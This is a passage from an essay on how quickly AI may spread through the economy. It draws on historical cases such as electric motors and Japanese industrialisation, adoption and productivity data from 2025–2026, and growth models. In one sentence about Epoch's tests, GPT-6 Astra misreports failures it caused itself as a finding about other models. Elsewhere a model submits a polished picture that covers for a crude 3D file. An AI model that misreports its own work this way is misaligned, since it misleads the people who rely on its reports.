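| *Encyclopédie* subscriptions (Squicciarini and Voigtländer) | Faster city growth after industrialisation began | Decades | Industries with innovative technology |
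| Japanese technical books (Juhász and colleagues) | Exports up 12 points a year faster in industries with higher scores | About 20 years after the 1871 dictionary | Industries that could use British inventions |
| US patent libraries (Furman and colleagues) | 18% more patents | Within 5 years | Chemistry |
| Loss of foreign research, 1914–1926 (Iaria and colleagues) | About 30% lower output for the worst-affected fields | During the war and boycott | The most productive scientists |

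The American inventors and the wartime scientists were already doing research, so a change in what they could read soon affected their work. Japan first had to create a technical vocabulary, translate the books and train people to use them. The measures also differ in how closely they reflect material prosperity, since patents and papers can increase within a few years without making the average person richer.

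New technologies usually take much longer to spread between countries. In a 2010 study of 15 technologies in 166 countries, the economists Diego Comin and Bart Hobijn found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention. Newer technologies spread faster than older ones, so 45 years is probably too long for something invented today. Juhász and colleagues use this average to explain why Japan in the 1880s was still learning to use British inventions from before 1852.

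After a technology reaches a country, its use can also take a long time to spread. *Technology Diffusion*, a survey chapter, points out that measures of whether a country has adopted a technology leave out how intensively people use it. England had mechanised cotton spinning early in the nineteenth century, and many other countries had some spinning machinery by 1911. But Britain and the United States had 61% of the world's factory spindles that year, while the countries on the margins of the industrial economy together had 22%.

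### Why factories were slow to gain from electric motors

Even in rich countries, people who knew about a technology could take decades to adopt it. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known example in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Central power stations were supplying electricity in New York and London by 1882. At the end of the century, electric motors still provided less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took about another twenty years to reach half. Manufacturing productivity did not rise sharply until the 1920s.

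The delay was largely due to factory design. A steam-powered factory had one large engine that turned long shafts, usually along the ceiling, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Owners often built upwards to keep the machines close to the engine, and placed each machine where a shaft could reach it. The shafts had to keep turning even if only a few machines were in use.

At first many factory owners replaced the steam engine with a large electric motor and kept the shafts and belts, or used several motors to drive groups of machines. This saved some fuel but left the work organised much as before. The larger gains came from giving each machine its own motor. Workers could then switch machines on and off separately, and managers could arrange the machines in the order of the work. Factories no longer had to support heavy shafts, so they could be lighter, single-storey buildings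 that were better lit and made materials easier to move.

Owners often needed a new building to get these benefits, and many had a working factory that was not worth demolishing. Engineers and architects also had to learn the new designs, and power companies had to supply cheap electricity over wide areas. David calculated that the growth of electric motor capacity could account for about half of the increase in manufacturing productivity growth in the 1920s. His estimate rests on a statistical association, so it may include the effects of other changes that came with the new factories.

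David offered the comparison as a possible explanation for why computers had not yet raised measured productivity. Dittmar notes that evidence of gains from computers began to appear in the mid-1990s. AI could face a similar delay if firms have to reorganise their work to get much out of it. Electricity shows that a very useful technology can take forty years to raise productivity, but it is weak evidence of whether the next one will.

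### When the reader is not human

The main objection to using this history to forecast the effects of digital minds is that people did the reading in every case. A book was of little use to someone who could not understand it or had no training in the subject, and teachers were scarce. A digital mind could supply the skill along with the text. An AI system can already translate a manual, explain its terms and answer questions about a particular machine. A town with no engineer could in effect gain one who had read every engineering manual, and as many copies of that engineer as its computers could run.

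Instant translation and expert advice would have removed much of the delay in Japan. Ishikawa Masatatsu, an adviser who helped set up the country's first cotton-spinning mill, could not read English, so he had to wait a year for a translator to put one book on spinning into Dutch. The mill opened eleven years after he was hired. Nationally, 34 years passed between the first English–Japanese dictionary in 1862 and the end of the rapid rise in manufactured exports in 1896. If this help had eliminated the first 21 years, leaving only the 13-year rise, the whole process would have been about 2.6 times faster. This estimate is rough at best. Better advice might also have shortened the 13 years, but Japan spent some of the earlier period on schools, roads, telegraphs and tax reform, which translation would not have replaced.

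The history may underestimate what a digital mind could do with existing text. French cities with more subscribers to the *Encyclopédie* grew faster, but those with higher literacy alone did not. When foreign research stopped arriving, the most productive scientists lost the most. Both findings suggest that recorded knowledge is worth more to people with greater skill. If so, making expert readers abundant could have a larger effect than making books cheap, particularly in places that have had few experts.

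Other delays did not depend on anyone's ability to read. A digital mind could have designed a good electric factory in the 1890s, sparing engineers some of the learning that took them decades, but the owner would still have had to pay for a new building while the old one still worked. Nobody has measured how much of the forty-year delay came from lack of knowledge and how much from old buildings and expensive electricity. In China, better readers would not have protected farms and factories from the Great Leap Forward unless the government had listened to them.

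## How quickly firms and workers have put AI to use

AI systems trained on much of the public record are already in wide use, so part of the claim about social change can be tested against data. Between October 2025 and November 2026, the share of real freelance projects that the best AI system could complete rose from 2.5% to 41.3%. The number of users grew by about half over nearly the same period. Economists have found only small effects on productivity and employment so far, though AI has already changed how programmers work.

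Researchers can test a new model within days, but surveys and official statistics take months. Most of the evidence on AI's effects therefore comes from models much weaker than those on sale in late 2026.

### What AI can do for a paying client

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tests whether an AI agent, a model that can use software and carry out many steps by itself, can do work that somebody paid for. Its 240 projects, most of them bought from freelancers on Upwork, include animated advertisements, floor plans, data analysis and 3D models of jewellery. The projects took professionals a median of 11.5 hours and cost a median of $200, while the means were 28.9 hours and $633.

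The agent gets the client's brief and any files the freelancer had. Human judges compare its work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. When the index appeared in October 2025, the best agent passed on 2.5% of projects. By mid-2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The 41.3% is the score of Fable 5.2, which Anthropic announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Anthropic reported a score of about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

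Better models account for only part of the rise. For its 2026 tests, the Center for AI Safety gave each agent more than 30 professional applications and up to 24 hours per project. It also added a second agent that criticised the work until it had no more criticisms or the money ran out. Fable 5 had a budget of up to $150 per project. If it had always spent the full amount, each acceptable result would have cost about $950 at its 15.8% success rate, more than the average freelancer charged. At a 41.3% success rate, the same budget would come to about $360 per acceptable result.

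The index leaves out physical work, projects that involve dealing with people, and work whose results take time to judge, such as improving a website's search ranking. Every project also comes with a complete brief. Most jobs include a good deal of what the index omits, so 41.3% is probably too high an estimate of how much remote work AI could take over.

Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models the regular work of Epoch AI's staff, such as designing graphics and planning research. The best two, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch applies to employees, but Epoch would have rejected or sent back the work on every task. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models. In a follow-up test,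 *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026), the newer models did not meet Epoch's standard either.

Epoch now partly automates one task, making basic charts, and has dropped it from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first try.

### How many people use it, and for how long

OpenAI reported 1.2 billion weekly users in its *DevDay 2026 Recap* in September 2026. ChatGPT had about 100 million weekly users in 2023 and more than 800 million in October 2025, according to Tech.eu. Google's Gemini app passed a billion monthly users in October 2026, according to PPC Land, though the two companies must be counting many of the same people.

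Firms have adopted AI widely too. In *Firm Data on AI*, Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia and found that 69% of the firms used AI. More than two thirds of the executives used it themselves in a typical week, but average use was only 1.5 hours a week. About nine in ten reported no effect on their firm's employment over the past three years, and about as many reported no effect on productivity, measured as sales per employee.

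An hour and a half is 3.75% of a 40-hour week. If a person works s times faster during a share h of their hours, their output rises by

h × (s − 1).

Doubling someone's speed for 3.75% of the week therefore raises their output by 3.75%. Even if everyone in a firm gained that much, the gain would be little more than 1% a year over three years. Sales per employee can easily change that much because of prices or a single large order, so some of the executives who saw no effect may have missed a small one.

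Estimates of adoption depend heavily on who answers and how the question is worded. Yotzov and colleagues note that recent estimates differ by more than a factor of ten. *More than Just Plug & Play* (Coyle, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) analyses British official data that give much lower figures than 69%, ranging from 24% of firms with fewer than ten employees to 44% of those with 250 or more.

Researchers agree more about how little firms use AI once they have it. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption among American firms as widespread but shallow. But in a survey by the consultancy McKinsey, reported in *The state of AI in 2026* (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), 40% of respondents from organisations with over $1 billion in revenue were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The figure for smaller organisations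 stayed at 22%.

### Productivity

Output per hour in American nonfarm businesses was 2.1% higher in the third quarter of 2026 than a year before, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. That is respectable growth, but at the low end of the range for the past two years.

| Measure | Late 2025 | Latest figure in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index, best agent | 2.5% | 41.3% | 16.5 times |
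| Weekly users of OpenAI's products | Over 800 million (ChatGPT) | 1.2 billion | About 1.5 times |
| Large organisations expanding AI agents | 27% | 40% | About 1.5 times |
| Annual growth in US output per hour | About 2.1% or more | 2.1% | No increase |

The first row exaggerates the contrast because it starts so close to zero, while a measure that starts at 27% can't grow sixteenfold. Still, the last row would show a surge in productivity if there had been one, and it doesn't.

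American productivity has grown faster since late 2022 than it did before the pandemic, and economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a Federal Reserve staff paper, concludes that AI has contributed little so far and that the pickup mostly reflects earlier causes. *A New U.S. Productivity Chapter?* (Cakir Melek and Miller, 2026) finds that a few industries account for most of the gains. Industries that use more AI have had faster productivity growth, but this explains little of the overall change.

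Some economists read the same figures more hopefully. In February 2026 the US government cut its estimate of job growth in 2025 from 584,000 to 181,000. Fortune (2026) reported that Erik Brynjolfsson, an economist at Stanford, took this as a sign that AI's effect on productivity was finally visible, because if fewer people produced the same output, each produced more. But the revision removed 403,000 jobs, about a quarter of one per cent of American employment, so on its own it changes output per worker very little. Imas, in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, a running review of the evidence, also began to see signs of AI in the aggregate data in March. Torsten Slok, chief economist of the investment firm Apollo, saw none in February, and more recently wrote that revenue per worker had been flat at large American companies outside the biggest technology firms.

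AI's clearest effect on the economy so far comes from the spending to build it. Carollo and colleagues find that spending on data centres and the prices of some goods they need have risen sharply, enough to raise overall inflation. A July 2026 note from the Federal Reserve reports that AI investment is leading growth, while data on output and jobs show little sign of broad change. This spending raises measured output even if nobody works faster yet, so rapid economic growth during the building boom is weak evidence that AI has transformed other industries.

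### Young workers

If AI were replacing people, beginners would probably be affected first, since much of what they know comes from books and courses. The best-known study, *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025) by Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, used payroll records covering millions of Americans. Between late 2022 and mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI fell by 13% relative to the least exposed. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew.

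The comparison allowed for changes that affected a whole firm, so a general slump at technology companies can't explain the result. But something else might have affected junior staff in those occupations in particular. Many firms hired too many programmers during the pandemic, and interest rates rose sharply in 2022. Another 2025 study, by Seyed Hosseini and Guy Lichtinger, also found that junior employment fell at American firms that adopted generative AI, mainly because they hired fewer people rather than dismissing more.

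Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard (2025) found a different result in Denmark. They linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 AI-exposed occupations to official data on pay and hours, and ruled out an average effect of chatbots larger than about 1% on either. Their data end in 2024, when chatbots could do much less, and Danish employers may have responded more slowly than American ones.

Economists who reviewed the evidence in 2026 tend to think AI has had a small effect on early-career workers. Carollo and colleagues see some effect on this group and on a few narrow occupations. *What is really happening to jobs?*, from the Stanford economics institute SIEPR, concludes that AI may be partly responsible for new graduates' difficulty in finding work but has probably had little effect on total employment.

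Executives in Yotzov and colleagues' survey expect AI to reduce employment at their firms by 0.7% over three years, while American employees expect it to increase employment by 0.5%. Freelancers would be among the first to lose work if clients could give their projects to an agent. *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study by OpenAI with Upwork, found that clients were asking for different combinations of skills, and that projects involving AI had larger budgets and more hours. The results so far show that freelancers' work is changing, with no sign of collapse, though both companies profit from such projects.

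### Why software moved first

Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code contributions in September 2026, according to Infobae's report on the company's securities filing. Each engineer contributed over 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter as in 2024, though the company didn't necessarily develop its products 45 times faster. In a September post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development work in August, so people evidently still led most of it.

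Outside the AI laboratories, the clearest examples are rewrites of existing programs. Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, had about 535,000 lines of code in the language Zig. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, describes how one engineer supervising Claude moved it to another language, Rust, in 11 days, or nearly 49,000 lines a day. GitHub took about three and a half months to rebuild the software behind its Copilot agent as more than 800,000 lines of Rust. Engineer's Codex reports that the engineer who did most of the work put the AI bill at about $120,000 and estimated that a team would once have needed a year or two.

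Rewriting a program suits AI because the old version shows what the new one should do. A computer can run both on thousands of inputs and report every difference, so the agent learns within seconds whether a change worked. Other programming has some of this advantage, since compilers and automated tests catch many mistakes and engineers can undo a bad change. An architect has no equally quick way to test whether a client will like a house.

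Programmers also already keep most of what their work requires on a computer. An AI agent can read the code, the record of past changes and the bug reports, so missing local and tacit knowledge limits it less in a software firm than elsewhere. The people who build AI systems are programmers and could try each improvement on their own work. A software firm doesn't need a new building to benefit from AI, whereas many factories needed one to benefit from electric motors.

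Even so, writing code much faster may not speed up the business as a whole. Peck (2026), in *AI's anti-change agents*, reports a workplace consultant's observation that AI has sped up coding but not decisions about what to do with the code, which then become the bottleneck.

Cheaper programming is starting to affect other companies' spending, though. Nearly a third of respondents in Tinkoff and colleagues' survey said their organisations had decided against buying some software because they could build it themselves with AI.

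### Slow organisations

*AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, gives the best-known argument that AI will spread slowly. They separate four stages: researchers invent a method, companies build products with it, people start to use the products, and organisations change how they work to get the full benefit. AI may move through the first stage quickly, but the last can take decades because it depends on how fast people, firms and laws change. AI spreads even more slowly where mistakes are dangerous. One of their examples is a hospital program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in its developer's own tests, but an outside evaluation found that it missed two thirds of cases.

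Narayanan and Kapoor argue that hours of use matter more than the huge number of users, because signing up for a chatbot is cheap and easy. They cite a 2024 survey in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. The average of 1.5 hours a week that executives reported a year later is slightly above the top of that range.

Their account predicts that well-run firms will benefit first, and some evidence supports this. Coyle and colleagues compared AI with other technologies in British firms and found that AI use was more strongly linked to good management practices, such as setting targets well. This is a correlation, and well-run firms may also have more money or better-educated staff, but the stronger link for AI suggests that it requires more reorganisation than most technologies do.

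Managers describe the same difficulty. One executive told Peck's dinner companions about inheriting a $10 million AI bill with no clear account of what the money had bought. Others thought they might have to redesign entire processes. Central Banking's *Firms, not tech, set pace of AI adoption, economists tell Warsh* (2026) reports that economists advising the head of the Federal Reserve hold a similar view, that the pace of adoption depends on firms rather than on the technology.

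Software is the hardest case for Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect organisations in other industries to take decades to adapt to AI. Programmers changed their methods in a couple of years, so organisations can adapt quickly when the advantage is large and mistakes are easy to find. Their theory can explain this, since software firms had little to rebuild, but only if the pace of adaptation depends on the industry and not on something common to all organisations.

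### The cost of checking

Frey (2026) argues in *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* that AI creates its own bottleneck. Unlike a spreadsheet or a search engine, a language model can invent a plausible but wrong answer, so anyone answerable for the result has to check it. Checking takes time and much of the expertise that AI was supposed to replace, a burden Frey calls the "verification tax". The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, for example, recently filed a court motion containing invented citations, which the opposing lawyers found before the firm did.

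A simple formula shows how much this matters. Suppose that a task takes T hours by hand, and that briefing an AI system and checking its work takes c hours. If the result is acceptable with probability a, and a person does the task from scratch whenever it is not, the average time is

c + (1 − a) × T.

Using AI saves time only if c is less than a × T. In the table, T is 11.5 hours, the time the median Remote Labor Index project takes, and c is one hour of briefing and checking.

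| Acceptable results | Average hours | Speed compared with working by hand |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 12.2 | 0.94 times |
| 15.8% | 10.7 | 1.1 times |
| 41.3% | 7.8 | 1.5 times |
| 90% | 2.2 | 5.3 times |

Raising the success rate sixfold, from 2.5% to 15.8%, turns a small loss of time into a small saving. Most of the benefit comes later, as failures become rare. If checking took three hours, even the model with a 41.3% success rate would make the work only about 1.2 times faster. The formula is too pessimistic in one way, because people can often repair a poor draft or use AI for only the easy parts.

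Frey cites a study in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer support staff by about 14%, with larger gains for beginners. The staff did standardised work that was easy to check. In a separate trial, AI made experienced programmers about 19% slower on their own projects. But that trial used tools from early 2025, so it is weak evidence about agents that can now rewrite a whole program.

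Automatic checking could remove much of the bottleneck, as it has in some programming and mathematics. It works less well when the result has no exact test. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index and tuned it to match human judgements of older models. When the judge graded two newer models, it accepted two to three times as many projects as people did. One of those models, GPT-5.5, had submitted an attractive picture of a bathroom made with an image generator, but its 3D model was crude and misshapen. Noticing this requires opening the 3D file, and AI agents are still poor at using the software needed to do that.

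Errors can get past human checkers too. Language models did most of the drafting for *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), and researchers at the RAND Corporation then checked and revised the text. The report discusses a survey in which AI researchers gave a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. The survey instructions were to consider whether automation was feasible and to ignore adoption. But the report attributes the later date partly to the need for economic deployment, which makes the 69-year gap look like an estimate of how slowly AI will spread. A person or a model could have made this mistake, and a checker would have needed to look up the original survey question to find it.

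### The reply that capability is still missing

Some writers doubt that slow organisations explain much of the delay in adopting AI. Dwarkesh Patel, who hosts an interview podcast about AI, argued in *Thoughts on AI progress* (2025) that a system as capable as a human employee would spread very quickly, because firms already hire people without redesigning their business around them. An AI employee could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and the company could copy it once it had learned the job. On this view, firms use AI so little because today's models can't learn a job as a person does, and once they can, past adoption rates will be a poor guide to how fast AI spreads.

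A whole brain emulation of an experienced accountant would fit this description. It would need a computer and a login, but an accounting firm wouldn't have to find a new way to use accountants.

AI systems can already remove some obstacles to their own use. Firms often put off new technology because it won't work with their old software, and the Bun and GitHub projects show how much cheaper replacing such software has become. Epoch's experience also supports Patel, because it handed its chart work to a model once the model could do it reliably, without a long reorganisation.

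Making AI more capable removes fewer of the obstacles that come from law and liability. A consultant told Peck that banks have held back some uses of AI because they fear having to pay for mistakes made by a customer's AI agent. A more capable agent would make fewer mistakes, but the bank would still need to know who pays for the rest. Hospitals and courts have similar rules about who must sign a decision, and those rules would still apply even if a model learned the job.

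The surveys so far can't separate the two explanations because they would have found little effect under either. Yotzov and colleagues questioned executives between November 2025 and January 2026 about the previous three years. At the time of the survey, the best agents could complete about 3% of the projects in the Remote Labor Index. Carollo and colleagues finished most of their analysis in June 2026, five months before Fable 5.2. Surveys from 2027 onwards will be a better test. If agents can complete most of the index's projects by then and firms outside software still report no gain, missing ability will be a much weaker explanation, and slow organisations and the work of checking AI output will be stronger ones.

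## How fast the whole economy could grow

Even people who agree that AI will soon do most mental work disagree widely about how it would affect economic growth. Output in the United States normally grows by about 2% a year. Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT, expects AI to raise American productivity by 0.71% over ten years, according to AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy*. Dario Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10–15% a year, and Sholto Douglas, a researcher at his company, advises people to expect "economic doublings" in the 2030s.

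In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, the economists Moll and Imas (2026) suggest estimating how much richer a country will be in 15 years and then working out the growth rate that implies, because rates that look small compound into very large changes.

| Annual growth | Time to double | Size after 15 years |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 1.3 times |
| 4.7% | 15 years | 2 times |
| 15% | 5 years | 8 times |
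| 30% | 2.6 years | 51 times |
| 100% | 1 year | 33,000 times |

### From research effort to faster progress

In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in less than ten years. Their argument has four steps.

1. Human research effort grows by at most 4% a year.
2. AI research effort grows about 25-fold a year. Better methods and larger training runs account for a factor of about ten, and growth in the number of computers that run the models for another 2.5.
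3. AI research effort will probably match that of people within two decades. If it then grew only fivefold a year, it would be about ten million times larger after a decade.
4. A century of progress in a decade requires total research effort to rise only about 600-fold.

The figure of 600 comes from a standard formula for the growth rate of technology:

growth rate = α × S^λ × A^(−β),

where S is research effort, A is the level of technology and α is a constant. MacAskill and Moorhouse set λ at 0.75, because researchers who work at the same time partly duplicate one another's work. They set β at 2.4, because progress gets harder as technology advances. To make the growth rate ten times higher at once, research effort has to jump by a factor of 10^(1/0.75), or about 21.5. To keep it there for a decade, effort then has to grow by 40% a year, which multiplies it by another 29. Together the two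 factors come to about 620.

The value of β comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. Since 1930 the effective number of researchers has risen about twentyfold, while technology has kept advancing at roughly the same rate. By the formula, each time the level of technology doubles, maintaining the same growth rate takes about nine times as much research effort. The 600-fold figure already accounts for this rising difficulty, which people often raise as an objection to forecasts of fast growth. The rising difficulty does imply that a boom would fade once AI research effort stopped multiplying.

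The argument is weaker on experiments and equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse allow for these by raising the required increase in AI effort to 10,000-fold, still far below ten million. But in a footnote they try a different formula, suggested by the economist Phil Trammell, in which the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each time research effort is multiplied by a given factor. This describes a world where extra researchers soon have little to do except wait for experiments. A ten-million-fold increase in effort then raises technological growth from 1.5% a year to about 20%, and they concede that the case is no longer clear once ideas also get harder to find.

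### Factories that build factories

New technology alone would not multiply the number of houses or power stations. MacAskill and Moorhouse attribute that kind of growth to an "industrial explosion", in which AI-controlled robots build factories that make more robots. Today, a firm that keeps buying machines eventually runs short of people to work with them, but robots would remove that limit.

In one example, automated factories can reproduce themselves in two years, a figure based on the one to three years it now takes to build a power plant or a high-tech factory. If three quarters of the factories make more factories, their number grows 1.75-fold every two years and doubles about every two and a half. They would grow 32% a year even if technology didn't improve.

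The return on a robot could be higher still. A robot that costs $100,000 and works around the clock might do the work of five people who each earn $50,000 a year. After $25,000 for power, repairs and wear, it would earn $225,000 a year and pay for itself in less than six months. This return would not last, because a large supply of robots would push down the price of the work they do. Raw materials would also become a constraint, though perhaps not for a long time. If solar panels needed as much copper as they do today, building enough to multiply the world's energy use by a hundred would take about 20 billion tonnes, three times the known and estimated resources. Miners would have to work much poorer ores, or engineers would have to use less copper.

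The economist Robin Hanson describes a faster expansion in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about a society of whole brain emulations. Raising and training a human worker takes about twenty years. Once one emulation had learned a job, a firm could copy it as soon as the firm had a computer to run the copy. Competition among the copies would push wages down to about the cost of the computer and its electricity. The supply of workers would then grow as fast as factories could make computers, and Hanson estimates that the economy would double about every month, which would make it about 4,000 times larger after a year.

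Hanson also extrapolates from the long history of growth. The human economy doubled roughly every 250,000 years under foraging, every 1,000 years under farming, and every 15 years in the industrial era, so growth sped up about 250-fold and then about 67-fold. Another jump of similar size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. Two past jumps are very weak evidence for a third, and a month is much less time than anyone now needs to build a factory. Tesla's Shanghai plant, an unusually quick project, took ten months.

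Emulations would also have to become cheap. The lowest estimate given earlier for running one emulation at human speed is 10^18 operations a second, which would take 2,500 of the chips used in the examples. At one kilowatt per chip and 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, the electricity alone would cost $200 an hour. Computing power per dollar has improved by about 1.5 times a year for six decades, according to Genewein and colleagues, and at that rate a hundredfold fall in cost would take about 11 years. Hanson's economy could start only after costs had fallen that far and someone had learned to emulate a brain.

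Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain why copying workers matters so much in economic theory. If an economy doubles its machines but not its workers, output less than doubles, because each worker has to look after more machines. If it doubles both, output doubles. If the larger economy also produces more new ideas, output more than doubles, so each doubling can come sooner than the last. Human population does not grow in step with income, but a workforce of AI systems could. Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine objections, including regulation and production bottlenecks, and conclude that none decisively rules out a tenfold acceleration. This is a modest conclusion, because such an acceleration could still be very unlikely.

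### Why Moll and Imas doubt double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept most of this in theory. They think an explosion in AI's abilities is already happening, and a model they teach to undergraduates can produce explosive growth. But they consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years, and suggest 4–5% as a more reasonable baseline. They think double-digit growth requires five conditions to hold at the same time.

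1. AI automates work quickly across the whole economy, including messy jobs.
2. People keep spending heavily on what AI has automated, and do not shift their spending to things that still need human company, scarce land or materials.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much of the value.
5. AI automates research, and technology advances explosively as a result.

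If each condition had a 70% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 17%. But they are not independent, since an AI system that could automate research could also automate messy jobs more easily. The fifth condition may not be necessary. The self-reproducing factories grow by 32% a year using existing technology, and one of Anthropic's economic scenarios, described below, reaches 15% with almost no contribution from faster research.

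The third condition is about demand, because workers who lose their wages to machines may no longer be able to buy what the machines make. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* notes that the economic papers behind the main forecasts had not discussed such a collapse in demand, and that every forecast in a large collection was for positive growth. So far, this is a gap in the research more than evidence that growth will be slow.

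In August 2026 Moll bet on his view. The *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) is about whether American output per person, after inflation, will rise by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. MacAskill and two others staked $60,000 that it will, while Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it won't. Growth is measured from the previous peak, so recovering from a recession doesn't count. At these odds, MacAskill's side profits on average if the chance of such growth is above 20%, so a person could take either side while thinking it unlikely by 2033.

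### A worked example

Much of the disagreement comes down to one number, the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily more of one product can make up for less of another. Suppose that 30% of spending goes on products that AI can make, and that AI makes their production x times more productive while everything else stays the same. Total output is then multiplied by

(0.3 × x^((σ − 1)/σ) + 0.7)^(σ/(σ − 1)),

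where σ is the elasticity. When σ is 0.5, this simplifies to

1/(0.7 + 0.3/x),

which is Amdahl's law again. Even if x is infinite, output rises by a factor of only 1/0.7, or 43%. When σ is 1, the formula becomes x^0.3, and a thousandfold gain raises output about eightfold.

The difference comes from how much more people buy when something gets cheaper. If AI makes legal advice almost free, people will use more of it. With an elasticity below 1, the increase is too small to keep legal advice's share of their spending from falling, and a larger share goes to things AI has not made cheaper. This happened to farming in the United States, which employed a large part of the workforce in 1900 and, after huge gains in productivity, now makes up less than 1% of the economy. With an elasticity of exactly 1, the products AI makes would keep their 30% share of spending however cheap they became.

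If the 43% gain were spread over 15 years, on top of ordinary growth of 2% a year, the economy would grow about 4.5% a year. The eightfold gain, spread the same way, would bring growth to about 17% a year. Moll and Imas do not derive their 4–5% baseline from this example, but it shows how the same amount of automation could lead to growth near that rate or far above it.

The 43% limit applies only if the people and machines that used to make the automated products do nothing else. If all of them could move to the other 70% of the economy, output would rise by a factor of (1/0.7)^2, an increase of about 104%. Over the same 15 years, total growth would then be about 7% a year. Moving them would take time, since lawyers, for example, cannot quickly become nurses.

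Economists have not settled the value of σ. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports published estimates both below and above 1. It uses 0.5, a value that goes back to a study of only three broad groups of occupations.

The same arithmetic shows that the argument about research depends on the elasticity assumed. MacAskill and Moorhouse treat thinking as 70% of research and physical work and equipment as the other 30%, with an elasticity of 1. Raising the combined effort 600-fold then takes about 9,300 times as much thinking, close to the 10,000-fold increase they allow for. With an elasticity of 0.5 and no extra equipment, even unlimited thinking would raise the combined effort only 3.3-fold. They reply that AI would design far better experiments and that the rewards would pay for more laboratories and robots. If so, the physical side of research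 would grow too, but only as fast as laboratories and robots could be built.

### What wider automation changes

The elasticity matters less as AI takes over more of the economy. This table shows how many times larger total output becomes when AI makes a given share of the economy 1,000 times more productive.

| Share automated | σ = 0.2 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.1 | 1.4 | 7.9 |
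| 60% | 1.3 | 2.5 | 63 |
| 90% | 1.8 | 9.9 | 500 |
| 99% | 3.2 | 91 | 930 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

In the first column, automating 99% of the economy only triples output, and automating the last 1% multiplies it by another 300. That column uses an elasticity of 0.2, as does a model by the Stanford economists Charles Jones and Tonetti (2026), who call the unautomated tasks "weak links". (This is not the Jones cited earlier on research budgets.) In their January 2026 draft, marked very preliminary, automation made output only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. Their March draft revised some of the historical estimates but still found that weak links slow the acceleration remarkably. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, an older chapter by Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones, showed that growth can even stay steady while automation becomes almost complete,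 because spending keeps shifting to the tasks that remain.

*Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) replies that this slow growth comes almost entirely from the elasticity, which stops mattering once AI has automated the weak links. The Jones and Tonetti model uses a century of data in which machines took over about 2% of the remaining tasks each year. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* objects that nothing in the model is specific to AI. Each earlier machine did a few tasks, so people kept doing the hard ones for a long time. A digital mind that could learn any job might automate the last tasks almost as quickly as the first. Nobody has observed such a mind at work in an economy, so the past rate of automation could be a poor guide, but there is no better measured rate.

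Robots matter here because AI that works only on computers can raise output only so far. Korinek and colleagues put cognitive occupations, such as management, sales and office work, at 62.4% of American employment. Workers receive about 60% of national income, so cognitive work accounts for roughly 37% of the economy. If AI made all of that work infinitely productive, output could rise by at most 60%, assuming an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. If robots also made physical work infinitely productive, the limit would be 2.5 times today's output.

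The remaining 40% of income goes to the owners of machines, buildings and land. Robots could build more machines and buildings, so this part would grow as well. Land, some minerals, and whatever people want only from other people would stay fixed. If these made up 5% of the economy, output could rise 20-fold, which would take growth of 22% a year to reach in 15 years. Cheap thinking alone therefore fits the slower forecasts fairly well, while the fastest ones depend on robots that can do almost everything else.

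Some of the disagreement is about what to measure. MacAskill and Moorhouse define their industrial explosion by physical output rather than gross domestic product (GDP), the value of everything an economy produces for sale. If robots made a thousand times as many goods and prices collapsed, GDP might rise by much less than a thousandfold. Moll and Imas also accept that GDP may miss part of the benefit. Both pairs could be right if factories multiplied quickly while people spent most of their money on housing and care.

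### Anthropic's three scenarios

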